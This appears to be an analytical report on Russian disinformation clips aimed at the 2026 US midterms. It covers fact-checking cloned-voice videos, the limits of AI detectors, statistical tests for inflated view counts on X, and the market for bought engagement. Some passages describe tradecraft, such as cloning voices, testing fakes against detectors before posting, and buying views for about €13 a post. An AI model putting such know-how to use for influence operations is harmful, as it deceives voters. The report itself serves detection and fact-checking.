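The Insider also reports the quotation about immigrants and cheap groceries attributed to Roy Cooper, but doesn't describe a check of its wording. A checker could first find out when and where Cooper is supposed to have said it. If the clip gives a date or shows a particular event, the full recording may show whether he did. Otherwise, the best search terms are the unusual ones, such as "12 to 15 million" together with "groceries". Cooper might have used the figure in another context, in which case the clip would distort a real remark.

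If Cooper had said this on camera during a competitive Senate race, his opponent's campaign would probably have used it in attack ads within days. If the campaign never used it, Cooper very likely didn't say it. The absence of such ads is better evidence than a denial from Cooper's own staff, because his opponent has no reason to protect him.

Allegations of private misconduct are the hardest to check. In late October, for example, a one-minute Storm-1516 clip styled as a report by the Cleveland station WOIO claimed that four former staffers had accused the Ohio candidate Sherrod Brown of sexual assault. Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) traced the opening to a real newscast of 21 October. In both, the anchor begins with almost the same words, "Also breaking now", and the same time and temperature appear in the corner. The real report then turns to an attack ad in the race for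 governor.

The matching clock is excellent evidence that someone altered the broadcast and that the WOIO report is fake, but it doesn't prove that nobody ever accused Brown. Lead Stories also searched the station's website and news sites for the allegations and did not find them. Since the fake newscast is the only known source for the claim, there is no reason to believe it. A careful fact check still distinguishes the two conclusions, because the evidence that WOIO never broadcast the report is stronger than the evidence that nobody made the accusation.

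The fake also named one of the supposed accusers and described her as a former employee of Brown's office. Such details can mislead a checker. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes videos that misuse real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates. Confirming that a person exists, or even that she once worked for the senator, therefore doesn't support the story. The checker has to ask her about it, ideally using contact details found outside the post.

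### What a detector can show

Lead Stories ran two of these clips through Hive Moderation, a service that estimates whether speech is AI-generated. The Durst clip scored 97.9%, and a nine-second sample from the start of the Brown clip scored 88.4%.

These scores are not error rates, so a score of 88.4% doesn't mean that Hive is wrong about such clips 11.6% of the time. To judge how far to trust a detector, a checker needs to know how often it misses cloned speech and how often it flags real speech on recordings like the ones in question. Results from clean studio recordings may not apply to a short clip compressed by X with music under the voice. A sample can also mix real and synthetic speech. The Brown sample came from the part of the clip where the anchor's real opening words may still have been audible, which might explain its lower score, though this is a guess.

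A detector with known error rates can still mislead someone who ignores how common fakes are among the clips tested. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If a newsroom runs it on 1,000 clips from its tip line, 20 of which have cloned voices, it will flag 18 fakes and 49 real recordings, so only about a quarter of the flagged clips will be fake. If a researcher runs it on 1,000 clips from suspicious accounts, 800 of which have cloned voices, it will flag 720 fakes and 10 real recordings, so almost 99% of the flagged clips will be fake. Most of the difference comes from where the clips were found, so the detector's result isn't fully independent of the suspicion that prompted the test.

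A control recording makes a detector's score easier to interpret. For the Braeden clip, a checker could run both the fake and the original Cameo video through the same tool. If the original scores low and the fake scores high, the actor's normal voice and the quality of his phone's microphone are unlikely to explain the result. The same comparison would work for the WOIO anchor. But a checker who has the original can usually settle the question by listening to it. Detectors are most useful when there is no original to compare, although their scores are also hardest to interpret then.

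AI detectors also estimate only whether speech or images are synthetic, not whether a report is true. Many honest videos have synthetic narrators, and a false video can get a low score. The Novoselic clip has no speech for a detector to test. A tool that looks for AI-generated faces might correctly classify the face in the Milano clip as real, since the falsification Lead Stories found was in the sound and the captions. Operators can test their clips on public detectors before posting and keep whichever version scores lowest.

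Experts can also disagree about how a fake video was made. In October 2024, a viral video showed a man claiming that Tim Walz, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, had assaulted him. *Deepfake or cheapfake?* (Williams, 2024) reports that AI specialists agreed the video was fake but disagreed about how it was made. The fact-checkers' verdict allowed for either an impersonator or AI. They were right to leave this open, because fact-checkers can be confident that a video is false without knowing how it was made, and calling it a deepfake could force them to issue a correction later.

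### The operation's AI tools

Matryoshka was using AI before the midterm campaign. Recorded Future (2024) judged that the operation "almost certainly" used generative AI to make its content more professional and appealing, and described its use of AI voiceovers and images as exploratory. If Matryoshka made most of the September 2026 celebrity clips, it was routinely using synthetic voices by then.

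Making these clips doesn't require advanced equipment, only a voice-cloning program, real footage and an ordinary video editor. Either a person or a language model could write the scripts, and it's hard to tell which from the finished text. Cloning a voice takes much less effort than generating a convincing video of a famous face, which the operators avoid by reusing Cameo footage. This may be why the videos look fairly crude even though much better video tools are available. The operators make several fakes a day, so speed probably matters more to them than quality.

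A high Hive score means that a voice is probably synthetic, but it doesn't identify the program that made it or the person who used it. If investigators could identify the program, its maker might be able to search its records for the script and find the account that submitted it. This would work only if the operators used an online service that keeps such records, rather than a voice-cloning model running on their own computer.

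## Testing whether a view count is inflated

Nobody outside X can look up which of a post's views are fake. Outsiders can only compare the post's view growth and people's reactions to it with those of ordinary posts. The Matryoshka clips look very strange on both measures, at least in the figures journalists have reported.

### The October 2026 finding

Bloomberg reported inflated counts of tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of views. According to Meduza, which summarised the story a week later, the clips could reach 200,000 views in the first hour, after which the counts stopped changing. Meduza attributes the counts to "fake engagement", which must mean fake views, since the posts drew almost no likes or reposts.

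The summary doesn't include a sample size, the method used to take the readings or the name of the researcher who took them, although The Stochastic Parrot credits the plateau to Antibot4Navalny. So it's unclear whether 200,000 views was typical or the most extreme case. "Almost no" likes is also vague. For a post with 200,000 views, 150 likes is a rate under 0.1%, which is very low, but for a post with 20,000 views it's 0.75%, which could easily be genuine.

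Two years earlier, the BBC's *FBI issues warning over two fake election videos* described similar signs. The clips had tens of thousands of views but very few comments, and came from accounts with few followers, which the BBC called tell-tale signs of bots. These signs are visible in a single screenshot. The 2026 finding adds the timing of the views, which is harder to explain as real viewing.

The finding applies only to Matryoshka. Meduza also mentions Storm-1516's post about James Talarico, but its article gives no sign that anyone tested that post's view count.

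### The growth curve

Ordinary posts gain views quickly at first, then more slowly. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) collected about 22,000 posts in January 2023, weeks after Twitter began displaying view counts, and read each post's count 99 times over roughly half an hour. On average, views came fastest 72 seconds after posting. The median post had 3.75 times as many views after 24 hours as after the first 20 minutes. They also followed about 5,000 posts for eleven hours and checked them again after a day. Half of these posts had received half of their first day's views within 79.5 minutes.

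A fast start is therefore normal, even one that brings half of the day's views in the first hour. The Matryoshka pattern is unusual because the views stop after the initial burst.

The same data give a rough idea of what should have come. Pfeffer and colleagues found that the number of new views per second falls roughly in proportion to the time since posting, which means that the total grows like a logarithm:

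V(t) = k × ln(at + 1)

V is the total number of views after t minutes, k scales the curve to the size of the post, and a sets how soon the growth slows. Setting a to about 0.165 reproduces the median 3.75-fold rise. The curve then reaches half of its 24-hour total after about 88 minutes, fairly close to the 79.5 minutes the researchers measured on the other group of posts. The table scales this curve to 200,000 views at one hour and compares it with views that arrive at a steady rate and then stop.

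| Time since posting | Ordinary curve | Steady delivery, then a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 82,000 | 33,000 |
| 30 minutes | 149,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 hour | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 hours | 254,000 | 200,000 |
| 6 hours | 343,000 | 200,000 |
| 24 hours | 458,000 | 200,000 |

The steady rate in the last column is an assumption, since Meduza gives no readings from within the first hour. The later rows don't depend on that assumption. An ordinary post on this curve would gain about 54,000 views in its second hour, while the Matryoshka posts reportedly gained none.

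Views from a real audience tail off because people come across a post at different times. Some followers open the app after work, and a late repost brings in a few hundred strangers. Software set to deliver 200,000 views can stop when it reaches that number. An abrupt stop therefore suggests that one source supplied nearly all the views and then shut off.

But the curve comes from posts with far fewer views. In the half-hour sample, the median post had 7 views, only about 0.5% had more than 1,000, and the most-viewed post had 43,870. Some posts followed a different curve, in which views rose quickly to a maximum and then flattened out. Pfeffer and colleagues assumed that these posts had stayed within a small part of the network, with few or no reposts. Between the first and third day, 29.6% of posts gained no views.

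A post with genuine views can plateau early and have no reposts. If an account has 40 followers and all of them have seen its latest post, the view count stops rising. This doesn't explain a plateau in a post that has just reached 200,000 people in an hour, because that post has clearly spread far beyond the author's friends and millions of other users still haven't seen it.

The speed of the rise is weaker evidence of inflation than the stop, because a film star's real account could gain views just as fast. Gaining 200,000 views in an hour means about 56 a second, more in one second than the average post in the sample got in half an hour (46.2).

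The 2023 figures may also be out of date. X has changed its recommendation system since then, and since June 2023 it has restricted the academic data access that the study relied on (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024, *Revealing The Secret Power*). There doesn't seem to be an equally detailed study of more recent posts. Someone testing a suspicious post can partly make up for this by using the same software to log several ordinary posts of similar size on the same evening. If their counts freeze at the same moment as the suspicious post's, the problem is probably X's counter or the logging software.

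### The engagement rate

Suppose a post with 200,000 views has a total of 40 likes, replies, reposts and quote posts. Meduza gives no exact engagement figure, so the 40 is only an illustration. Engagement divided by views is 40 ÷ 200,000, or 0.02%.

Whether that is low depends on what is typical on X. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes about 40 million posts on the US election from May to November 2024. The average post had 2,108 views, 39.35 likes, 8.31 reposts, 3.81 replies and 0.63 quote posts. That is 52.1 interactions, or about 2.5% of views. At this rate, a post with 200,000 views would have about 4,900 interactions, more than 120 times as many as in the example.

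Dividing one average by another gives popular posts most of the weight, which is useful here because the suspicious posts also look popular. The result would be a poor baseline for small posts, because the median post in the same data had 17 views and no likes, replies or reposts, so its engagement rate was zero.

Engagement rates also tend to fall as views rise. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (2026), a study of 44,331 videos about the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, finds that likes rise in proportion to views raised to the power of 0.829, and comments in proportion to views raised to the power of 0.618. A video with 100 times the views would have about 46 times the likes and 17 times the comments. If engagement on X followed the exponent for likes, going from 2,108 views to 200,000 would lower the expected rate from 2.5% to about 1.1%, or around 2,300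 interactions. This adjustment lowers the expected rate too much, because the 2.5% already reflects mostly large posts, but even so, the suspicious post's 40 interactions are far too few.

The way X recommends posts makes the low rate even harder to explain. For each user, the system that Li and Gao studied gathers about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. It predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each one, and ranks the posts by a weighted sum of these predictions. X changed some of the weights in 2026 but kept this basic method. An account with few followers depends on recommendations to reach a large audience, and if the first few thousand people who saw its post ignored it, the system should have shown it to few others.

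Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to unreliable sites and 46.4% for posts linking to reliable ones, so likes and reposts made up more of the reaction to unreliable content. The comparison covers links rather than videos, but it suggests that a popular fake might get few replies. It doesn't support the idea that people watch scandalous fakes without liking them.

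Embarrassment doesn't explain much either. X now shows who liked a post only to its author and the people who liked it, so a viewer can like a clip calling Democrats paedophiles without colleagues finding out. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports that this change didn't increase engagement with such posts, so fear of being seen probably wasn't holding back many likes.

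A rate measured after one hour may be too low, because reactions can arrive later than views. In Li and Gao's data, replies peaked an average of 1.66 hours after posting, so it's worth calculating the rate again after a day. If views have stopped but likes are still arriving, the rate will rise a little, but a post with genuine views would need thousands of late reactions to rise from 0.02% to a normal rate.

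### When the likes are false too

A normal engagement rate doesn't show that the views are real. If the operators added 5,000 false likes to the post with 200,000 false views, its rate would be about 2.5%. Antibot4Navalny described Matryoshka accounts with inflated likes and reposts, but Bloomberg found that the posts had almost none. They may have looked at different posts, or the operators may have changed which counts they inflate.

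The ratio of likes to reposts can expose false likes. In the study of hidden likes, 153,704 posts by politicians, singers, gamers and other prominent accounts had about 5.8 likes for every repost overall, with about 4.5 for politicians and 30 for gamers. DFRLab's election-fraud video had 291 likes and no reposts. It should have had about 65 reposts at the politicians' ratio, and about ten even at the gamers' ratio.

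Outsiders can learn more from reposts because X still shows publicly who made them. In DFRLab's screenshot of accounts that had reposted one of the fraud videos, every account also routinely reposted content about cryptocurrency. It wouldn't be suspicious for one crypto enthusiast to worry about election fraud, but it is suspicious that every account on the list fit that description.

### Patterns across several posts

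A single post can have a strange history for a harmless reason, but if several posts share the same strange history, a harmless explanation has to account for all of them.

Near-equal view totals are one example. Views on X are normally very unequal. Among 18,884 original posts with links to news sites that Li and Gao examined, the most-viewed tenth received 98.1% of all views. Among the Swedish posts that Nazari and Smirnova logged, the most-viewed had only 1.6 times as many views as the least-viewed. Similar totals are less surprising when one account published all the posts, since roughly the same followers see each of them, or when the researcher collected only posts with more than 100,000 views. They are the strongest evidence of inflation when the posts come from unrelated accounts and the researcher found them by their content.

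Another sign of inflation is a high view count on a post from an account with few followers. The median author in Li and Gao's data had 194 followers, so 200,000 views on such an author's post would be more than 1,000 per follower. However, this ratio also varies widely for reasons unrelated to bots. Galeazzi and colleagues developed a score that adjusts a post's views for its author's popularity. On posts about the war in Ukraine, the median score of the newspaper The Kyiv Independent was about 12 times that of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, although the two had comparable popularity. On posts about the 2024 election, Donald Trump's median score was about four times Kamala Harris's. A ratio five or ten times higher than expected is therefore weak evidence of inflation. If the ratio is a thousand times higher, the post deserves a closer look, though it could have reached that level with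 genuine views if X recommended it widely.

It would probably be stronger evidence if the view counts on different posts started climbing at the same time, although nobody seems to have published a test of this on Matryoshka's posts. Suppose one account posts a clip at 9:00 and another posts a different clip at 9:40. Both counts stay below 100 until 10:05, then start climbing by about 3,000 views a minute. Ordinary posts usually grow fastest soon after publication, so something must have happened at 10:05. If no larger account shared both clips then, the simplest explanation is that someone started adding views to both.

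A falling view count is a useful sign of inflation on YouTube but perhaps not on X. For *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022), Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues recorded hourly view counts for about 270,000 videos from French news and politics channels. When a total fell, YouTube had removed more views in that hour than the video had gained. Pfeffer and colleagues found no posts on X with fewer views after three days than after one. X may discard false views before it displays them, or it may rarely remove any, so a total that never falls isn't evidence that X has checked the views and accepted them.

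### Innocent explanations

**Paid promotion** is the hardest of these to rule out because it can produce both main signs. X shows a promoted post until the advertiser's budget runs out, and then the count stops. People who didn't ask to see the post may not bother to like it. Promoted posts have ordinary view counts, according to X's help page. X's data interface separates organic views from promoted ones, but only the post's owner can get that breakdown, and only for 30 days.

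An honest account owner can show whether views came from advertising by sharing the breakdown. Matryoshka's operators won't, and the original owner of a hijacked account may no longer be able to log in. An outsider can look for people who saw the clip labelled as an advertisement, but finding nobody is only weak evidence that the clip wasn't advertised. Whether the views were bought as advertising matters because such views mostly come from real people. If X had sold Matryoshka 200,000 views, the operation would have paid X to reach a large American audience, which would be a much bigger story than bots inflating a view count. Nothing in Meduza's summary suggests this happened, but the growth curve and engagement rate can't rule it out.

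**A repost by a large account** can explain a sudden rise and a high view count on a small account. If 5% of an account's followers see its repost within an hour, it needs 4 million followers to supply 200,000 views. Such an account should stand out in the public list of reposters, though quote posts have to be checked separately. The owner might also undo the repost after an hour, which would stop most new views and remove the account from the list, so it helps to have saved the list early. But a real audience of that size would have left some likes, so a repost can explain a strange view curve but does not easily explain an engagement rate of 0.02%.

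**Embedding** the post in a news article can't have raised the count directly, because X doesn't count those views. An article could still send readers to X, but to cause the whole rise it would need to send 200,000 logged-in readers within an hour and then none. An article that popular should be easy to find, and its readers would probably keep arriving the next day.

**Limits imposed by X** could cause a plateau. X might notice a suspicious post after an hour and stop recommending it. According to Galeazzi and colleagues, X acknowledged in its 2024 terms of service that it sometimes makes posts less visible, but it doesn't always tell the author or anyone else. Their study also found that posts with external links had median scores about four times lower in the US election data and eight times lower in the Ukraine data. A link could therefore keep an honest post's count low, but it wouldn't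 explain why a count rises to 200,000 and then stops.

If X limited the post, its earlier views could still be real. The best check is the engagement before the plateau. If 200,000 people saw the clip in the first hour, they had the chance to like it before X hid it, and the post should have hundreds to thousands of likes. With only 40 likes, the limit might explain why the count stopped but not how it reached 200,000. It would also help to check whether the post still appears in search and on the author's profile, since views from there should continue at a low rate unless X has hidden the post completely.

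Promotion is the only one of the four explanations that fits both the abrupt stop in views and the missing engagement without further assumptions. Other explanations could combine to produce both, for example if a large account reposted a clip and then undid the repost just as X removed hundreds of likes from suspended accounts. That could happen once, but it doesn't plausibly explain a whole series of posts.

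### Avoiding false alarms

Applying these tests to every post on X would falsely accuse a huge number of people. An honest post with 17 views, the median in Li and Gao's data, would have no reactions about 65% of the time, even if each viewer had a 2.5% chance of reacting. It would probably also stop gaining views within a day or so. The tests make sense only for posts with enough views that a lack of reactions would be surprising.

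There is no established cutoff for larger posts. A researcher could set one by collecting, say, 300 posts about the midterms with 100,000 to 300,000 views each, from accounts with no sign of coordination. If none of them had an engagement rate below 0.05%, the true share of such posts below that rate would probably be under 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. A 0.05% cutoff would then be reliable enough for testing eight posts already suspected because they carried fabricated CNN videos, but not for scanning 10,000 popular posts, since up to 100 with genuine view counts could fall below it.

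The comparison posts might include some inflated ones, which would make low rates look more normal than they are. Some false views are probably unavoidable in any large sample. Castaldo and colleagues found that YouTube had removed views from 61% of the videos and about 90% of the channels, including those of established broadcasters, but the removed views came to only about 0.5% of the total. It's therefore more useful to estimate what share of a post's views is false than to ask whether it has any. If a newspaper's video has 200,000 views and 1,000 are false, the count is still a decent measure of its popularity. On Matryoshka's posts, false views appear to make up most of the total.

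An inflated count also doesn't show that the account's owner added the views. Meduza's *Russian Telegram channels are suddenly gaining thousands of suspicious new followers* (2026) describes an apparent bot attack in September 2026 that gave several independent Russian news outlets a sudden surge of Telegram subscribers. Nobody knew who was behind it. Anyone who took the new subscribers as proof that the outlets had bought followers would have accused the victims. A politician whose posts suddenly get 200,000 views with little or no response could be wrongly accused in the same way.

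### What X could confirm

X could answer most of these questions from its own records. Older research using Twitter's internal data shows roughly how detailed those records were, although X may log things differently now.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a "linger impression", which the app recorded whenever at least half of a post's area was visible for at least half a second. This is stricter than recording that a device had downloaded or displayed the post. If X still keeps both kinds of record, it could check whether the 200,000 views came from screens where the post stayed visible or from software that only loaded it. Twitter also inferred a country for each linger impression from the IP address. A clip about the midterms with 95% of its views from outside the United States would look suspicious, although operators can disguise their location.

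X could also count how many different accounts viewed the post. Outsiders can't tell whether the 200,000 views came from 200,000 accounts or from 2,000 accounts that each loaded the post 100 times. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) used data that showed repeat views, and counted several views by the same reader as one. X could then check when the accounts had joined, whether they had viewed the other Matryoshka clips in the same order, and how many it had since suspended. Its advertising records would show whether anyone had paid to promote the posts.

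Even these records might not identify every false view. If someone pays real people to open a post on their own phones, each view comes from a real account on an ordinary device and lasts as long as the buyer wants. X would have to infer the scheme from seeing the same people keep opening the same unrelated posts.

X could publish much of this without exposing any user. For each suspended post, X could report how many different accounts viewed it, what share of the views came from accounts that were later suspended, and what share came from advertising. Castaldo and colleagues asked YouTube for similar data, arguing that publishing the number of removed views raises no particular privacy problem when the number of remaining views is already public. With those three figures for the September clips, a journalist could estimate how much the view counts were inflated, rather than only report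 that they were "almost certainly inflated".

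## Where false views come from and what they can achieve

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) found that €10 bought 156,000 false views on X in late 2025. At that price, 200,000 views cost about €13, and 200,000 views on each of 100 posts cost about €1,300. Matryoshka's operators may have paid more, or nothing beyond the upkeep of their own bots. But at prices like these, a chance that it would help was reason enough to inflate a view count, so their motive is hard to infer.

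### Owned and hired accounts

An operator can get false views from accounts it controls or buy them from a seller. Using its own accounts lets the operator choose when the views arrive and keep the work secret from outsiders, but it has to replace the accounts that X suspends. A seller handles those replacements, and its customers typically order a fixed number of views, likes, comments or followers.

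Inauthentic X accounts cost about 1.3 euro cents each in Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' price survey, so 5,000 would cost about €65. X may count repeat views, in which case an operator wouldn't need a separate account for each view.

Owned and hired accounts look much the same to anyone outside X. Nazari and Smirnova described separate accounts that generated views for the Swedish clips, but those could have belonged to the operation or to a seller. A better clue comes from November 2024, when accounts that usually promoted cryptocurrency reposted election-fraud videos resembling Matryoshka's. DFRLab identified the accounts as a Chinese bot network. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the accounts behind bought engagement still mostly promote cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, so the 2024 network looks like one that anybody could hire. That evidence is only a resemblance,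 and it concerns reposts rather than the 2026 views.

### The NATO centre's experiment

The price of €10 comes from an experiment that the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has run six times since 2019. Between September and November 2025, its researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then bought engagement for these posts from ten sellers.

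For €252, the researchers received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. These total 99,045, and the followers they also bought presumably bring the total above the 100,000 units they report. They identified 30,011 inauthentic accounts that had delivered the engagement.

Five weeks after the purchase, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. This average gives each platform equal weight, and removal rates varied very widely between platforms.

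| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks | False engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok. They also give two figures for the share of fake accounts that X removed, about half in their summary and 82% in the detailed results. The higher figure is probably right, since the seven percentages average 50.4% only if X's is 82%.

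X removed more false engagement than any other platform, and the share still online had fallen from 62% in 2024 to 43%. It was much worse at acting on complaints. When the researchers reported a sample of the remaining inauthentic accounts, X removed 2.5% of them within five days.

It's unclear how far these results apply to views. A like or a comment can expose the account behind it, but X doesn't show outsiders who viewed a post, so most of the 30,011 accounts were probably identified through other kinds of engagement. The 43% figure also combines every kind of engagement, so X could be removing false likes quite effectively while leaving false views in place. That would fit Pfeffer and colleagues' finding that view counts on X didn't fall.

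In 2025, a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers cost more on X than on any other platform, and more than it had the year before. Of the four, only views fell in price on X. If sellers find likes hard to deliver on X and views easy, that alone could explain why Matryoshka's posts have so many views and so few likes.

The speed of delivery is harder to reconcile with an ordinary purchase. Across the seven platforms, sellers delivered about 76.5% of the engagement within 72 hours, and X was neither the fastest nor the slowest. The Matryoshka posts reached up to 200,000 views in one hour. Perhaps the operators used a faster seller or their own accounts, or views arrive sooner than comments and followers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues don't report a separate speed for views, so their data can't confirm the last explanation.

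### What advertising bought

The researchers also tested advertising on five of the platforms, including X, using accounts they had bought. The advertisements cost €130 and received 206,234 views and 200 likes. The researchers expected these views and likes to come naturally from people who saw the advertisements, and bought only fake comments for the same posts.

Those numbers give an engagement rate of about 0.1%, counting only likes. Paid promotion was already the hardest innocent explanation for Matryoshka's view counts to rule out. This result makes it harder still, because it shows that advertising can bring a post 200,000 views and almost no likes. The advertised views cost about ten times as much as false ones, but €130 is still trivial for a state-backed operation. The combined figure covers five platforms, so the rate on X alone may have been different.

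### The sellers

All ten sellers took payment in cryptocurrency. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of the researchers' ten payments, because the others went through services that pool many customers' money.

One seller, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 in 681 payments between September 2023 and October 2025, an average of $390. A seller labelled as British received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments, an average of $95. Even the smaller average would pay for more than a million views on X at the 2025 price. The first seller's income was very high in 2024 and dropped after that year's elections. Political customers could be one explanation, but the payments don't show what anybody bought.

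On X, some of the accounts that had delivered engagement to the researchers also reposted attacks on the Biden administration and the Democratic Party. On Bluesky, accounts of the same kind followed critics of Donald Trump. Either somebody paid for this political activity or the bots were copying popular posts to look like ordinary users.

### Popularity as persuasion

Bloomberg's summary of its story, which appears in Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), describes an "illusion of popularity". The illusion matters only if people respond to it, and experiments in other settings suggest that they often do.

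Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided into eight groups, which all started with no downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song.

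The eight groups ended up with different charts, which should have been similar if people had simply picked the songs they liked. Showing the download counts made the most popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs those would be. The effect was larger when the site also sorted the songs by downloads. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

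Those counts were real, but Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested false ones on 12,207 participants by inverting the chart, so that the most popular songs appeared to be the least popular. Most songs then gained or lost downloads in line with their false position. The very best songs eventually recovered, however, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall. This is probably the closest experiment to what Matryoshka does, and it suggests that a false count can create real popularity, but less reliably when people can judge the product for themselves.

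In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of false votes on a real news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a single false vote. A false upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to vote it up and raised final scores by 25% on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. This herding effect appeared for comments on politics, but not on every topic.

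The 32% is a relative increase. If 1,000 people see a post and 1% of them would normally like it, an increase of that size raises likes from 10 to about 13. A false number can't have much effect on a post that few real people see, and it doesn't by itself bring the post any viewers.

Downloading a song or upvoting a comment is a choice, whereas a view may mean only that a post appeared on a screen. Users who know this should give view counts less weight, though many presumably don't think about it.

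Research on misinformation is closer to this case, but it tests engagement figures other than view counts. Avram, Micallef, Patil and Menczer (2020), in *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation*, used a game that imitates a social media feed. Players saw news posts with varying engagement figures and could share, like or fact-check each one. When the figures were high, players were more likely to share or like posts from unreliable sources and less likely to fact-check them. The study did not measure what players believed afterwards.

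There seems to be little published work on whether a high view count, without likes, makes anyone believe a political claim. It might even make people doubt the claim, because a user who sees 200,000 views beside three likes could conclude that nearly everyone who saw the clip thought it was nonsense.

### Views and X's ranking code

A false count would matter much more if it made X show the post to real people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the ranking formula the company published in 2023 is a weighted sum of predicted reactions only. Seeing a post isn't one of those reactions, so a view adds nothing directly to the post's score.

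Watching a video is one of them, but it counts for very little. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists the 2023 weights as 0.005 for watching at least half of a video, 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. A predicted like therefore counted 100 times as much as a predicted view of that length, and a predicted reply 2,700 times as much.

The averages from Li and Gao's election posts show what this means in practice. Likes, reposts and replies came to about 1.87%, 0.39% and 0.18% of views. If X's predictions matched those rates, the average post would score:

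0.5 × 0.0187 + 1 × 0.0039 + 13.5 × 0.0018 ≈ 0.038

If every user watched a clip to the halfway point but only 0.02% liked it, the clip would score 0.005 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0002, or about 0.005. The ordinary post scores about seven times as high, even with this very generous assumption about how many people watch the clip.

In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply counts for 5.0 instead of 13.5, according to Li and Gao. If the other weights stayed the same, the ordinary post would still score more than four times as high as the clip. Its audience wouldn't necessarily be four times as large, because what users see affects how they react, and their reactions affect what X shows next.

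False views might still affect the score indirectly, by changing X's predictions. According to X's description of the code it released in May 2026, the system attaches engagement counts to candidate posts. If those counts include views, the model could learn how users respond to posts with many views and hardly any likes. It would most likely learn that users ignore such posts, and the false views would then make X less likely to recommend the clip.

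The published code doesn't show whether X favours posts with high view counts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version assembles a user's feed and found 13 places where it depends on something X hasn't released. These include the ranking model and the 30 ranking weights, which are all zero in the released code because X sets the real values elsewhere. Some of X's sources of candidate posts also rely on outside services. One of these unreleased parts could in principle favour posts with high view counts, although nothing in the audit suggests it.

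The posts' history is better evidence than the code. Their view counts leveled off after the bots stopped. If the false views had led X to recommend the clips widely, real users would have kept adding views.

Networks that do get recommended tend to leave different traces. In Moldova, EDMO found that one account had posted 140 comments in a few weeks, 37 of them on the AI-generated videos of a single other account. EDMO considers this an attempt to manipulate TikTok's algorithm. StratCom Moldova's *Public Awareness Report on Information Manipulation* (2026) describes 259 inauthentic TikTok accounts whose posts drew about 115.6 million views and 2.6 million interactions in three and a half months, an engagement rate of about 2.2%. Some of those interactions may also be false. An operator who wants a video recommended has good reason to supply reactions as well as views.

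Inflating view counts therefore probably doesn't get posts recommended on X, but the operators may not know that. People who sell false views have good reason to tell their customers that it works.

### Journalists as the audience

Matryoshka has tried to get journalists' attention since 2023, and its false views may serve the same purpose. An editor can easily ignore a fake with 300 views, but if the same fake shows 200,000, many voters seem to have seen it already, and a newsroom may feel that it has to respond.

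The timing fits this explanation rather well. According to VIGINUM, newsrooms start getting the link half an hour or more after a fake appears. If the 2026 posts gained most of their views within the first hour, the count would already have looked impressive when many of the journalists opened the link. The Swedish posts both tagged media organisations and had six-figure view counts.

Matryoshka had managed without large view counts before. CheckFirst's 250 fact-checks resulted from a campaign that relied heavily on emails and tags. The Insider got the American clips from Antibot4Navalny in September 2026, rather than noticing them because of a high view count. The count could still have affected how many other outlets thought the clips worth covering, but nobody seems to have asked editors.

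The inflated view counts became news in October, when Bloomberg's report on Matryoshka reached far more readers than a fact-check of one clip usually does. Those readers learned that the videos and their audience were both fake. That publicity is bad for a claim about Democrats, but better for an operation that wants people to think Russian influence is everywhere. Whether the operators wanted that is a guess, and they could hardly have planned on being caught.

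False views may help to impress politicians and celebrities as well as journalists. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for The Insider, reports that the people behind Doppelgänger tried to get Elon Musk and JD Vance to notice and repost their fake stories. One repost by someone like Musk could bring in more real viewers than months of bot activity. A high view count might make a busy politician or celebrity think a clip was already circulating and safe to share. There is no sign that this happened with the September clips.

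### Paymasters as the audience

Matryoshka presumably has a funder who wants to know what the money achieves. View counts are much easier to report than changes in American public opinion, which are nearly impossible to trace to one set of videos. Operators who expect to be judged on view counts can raise them for €13 a post.

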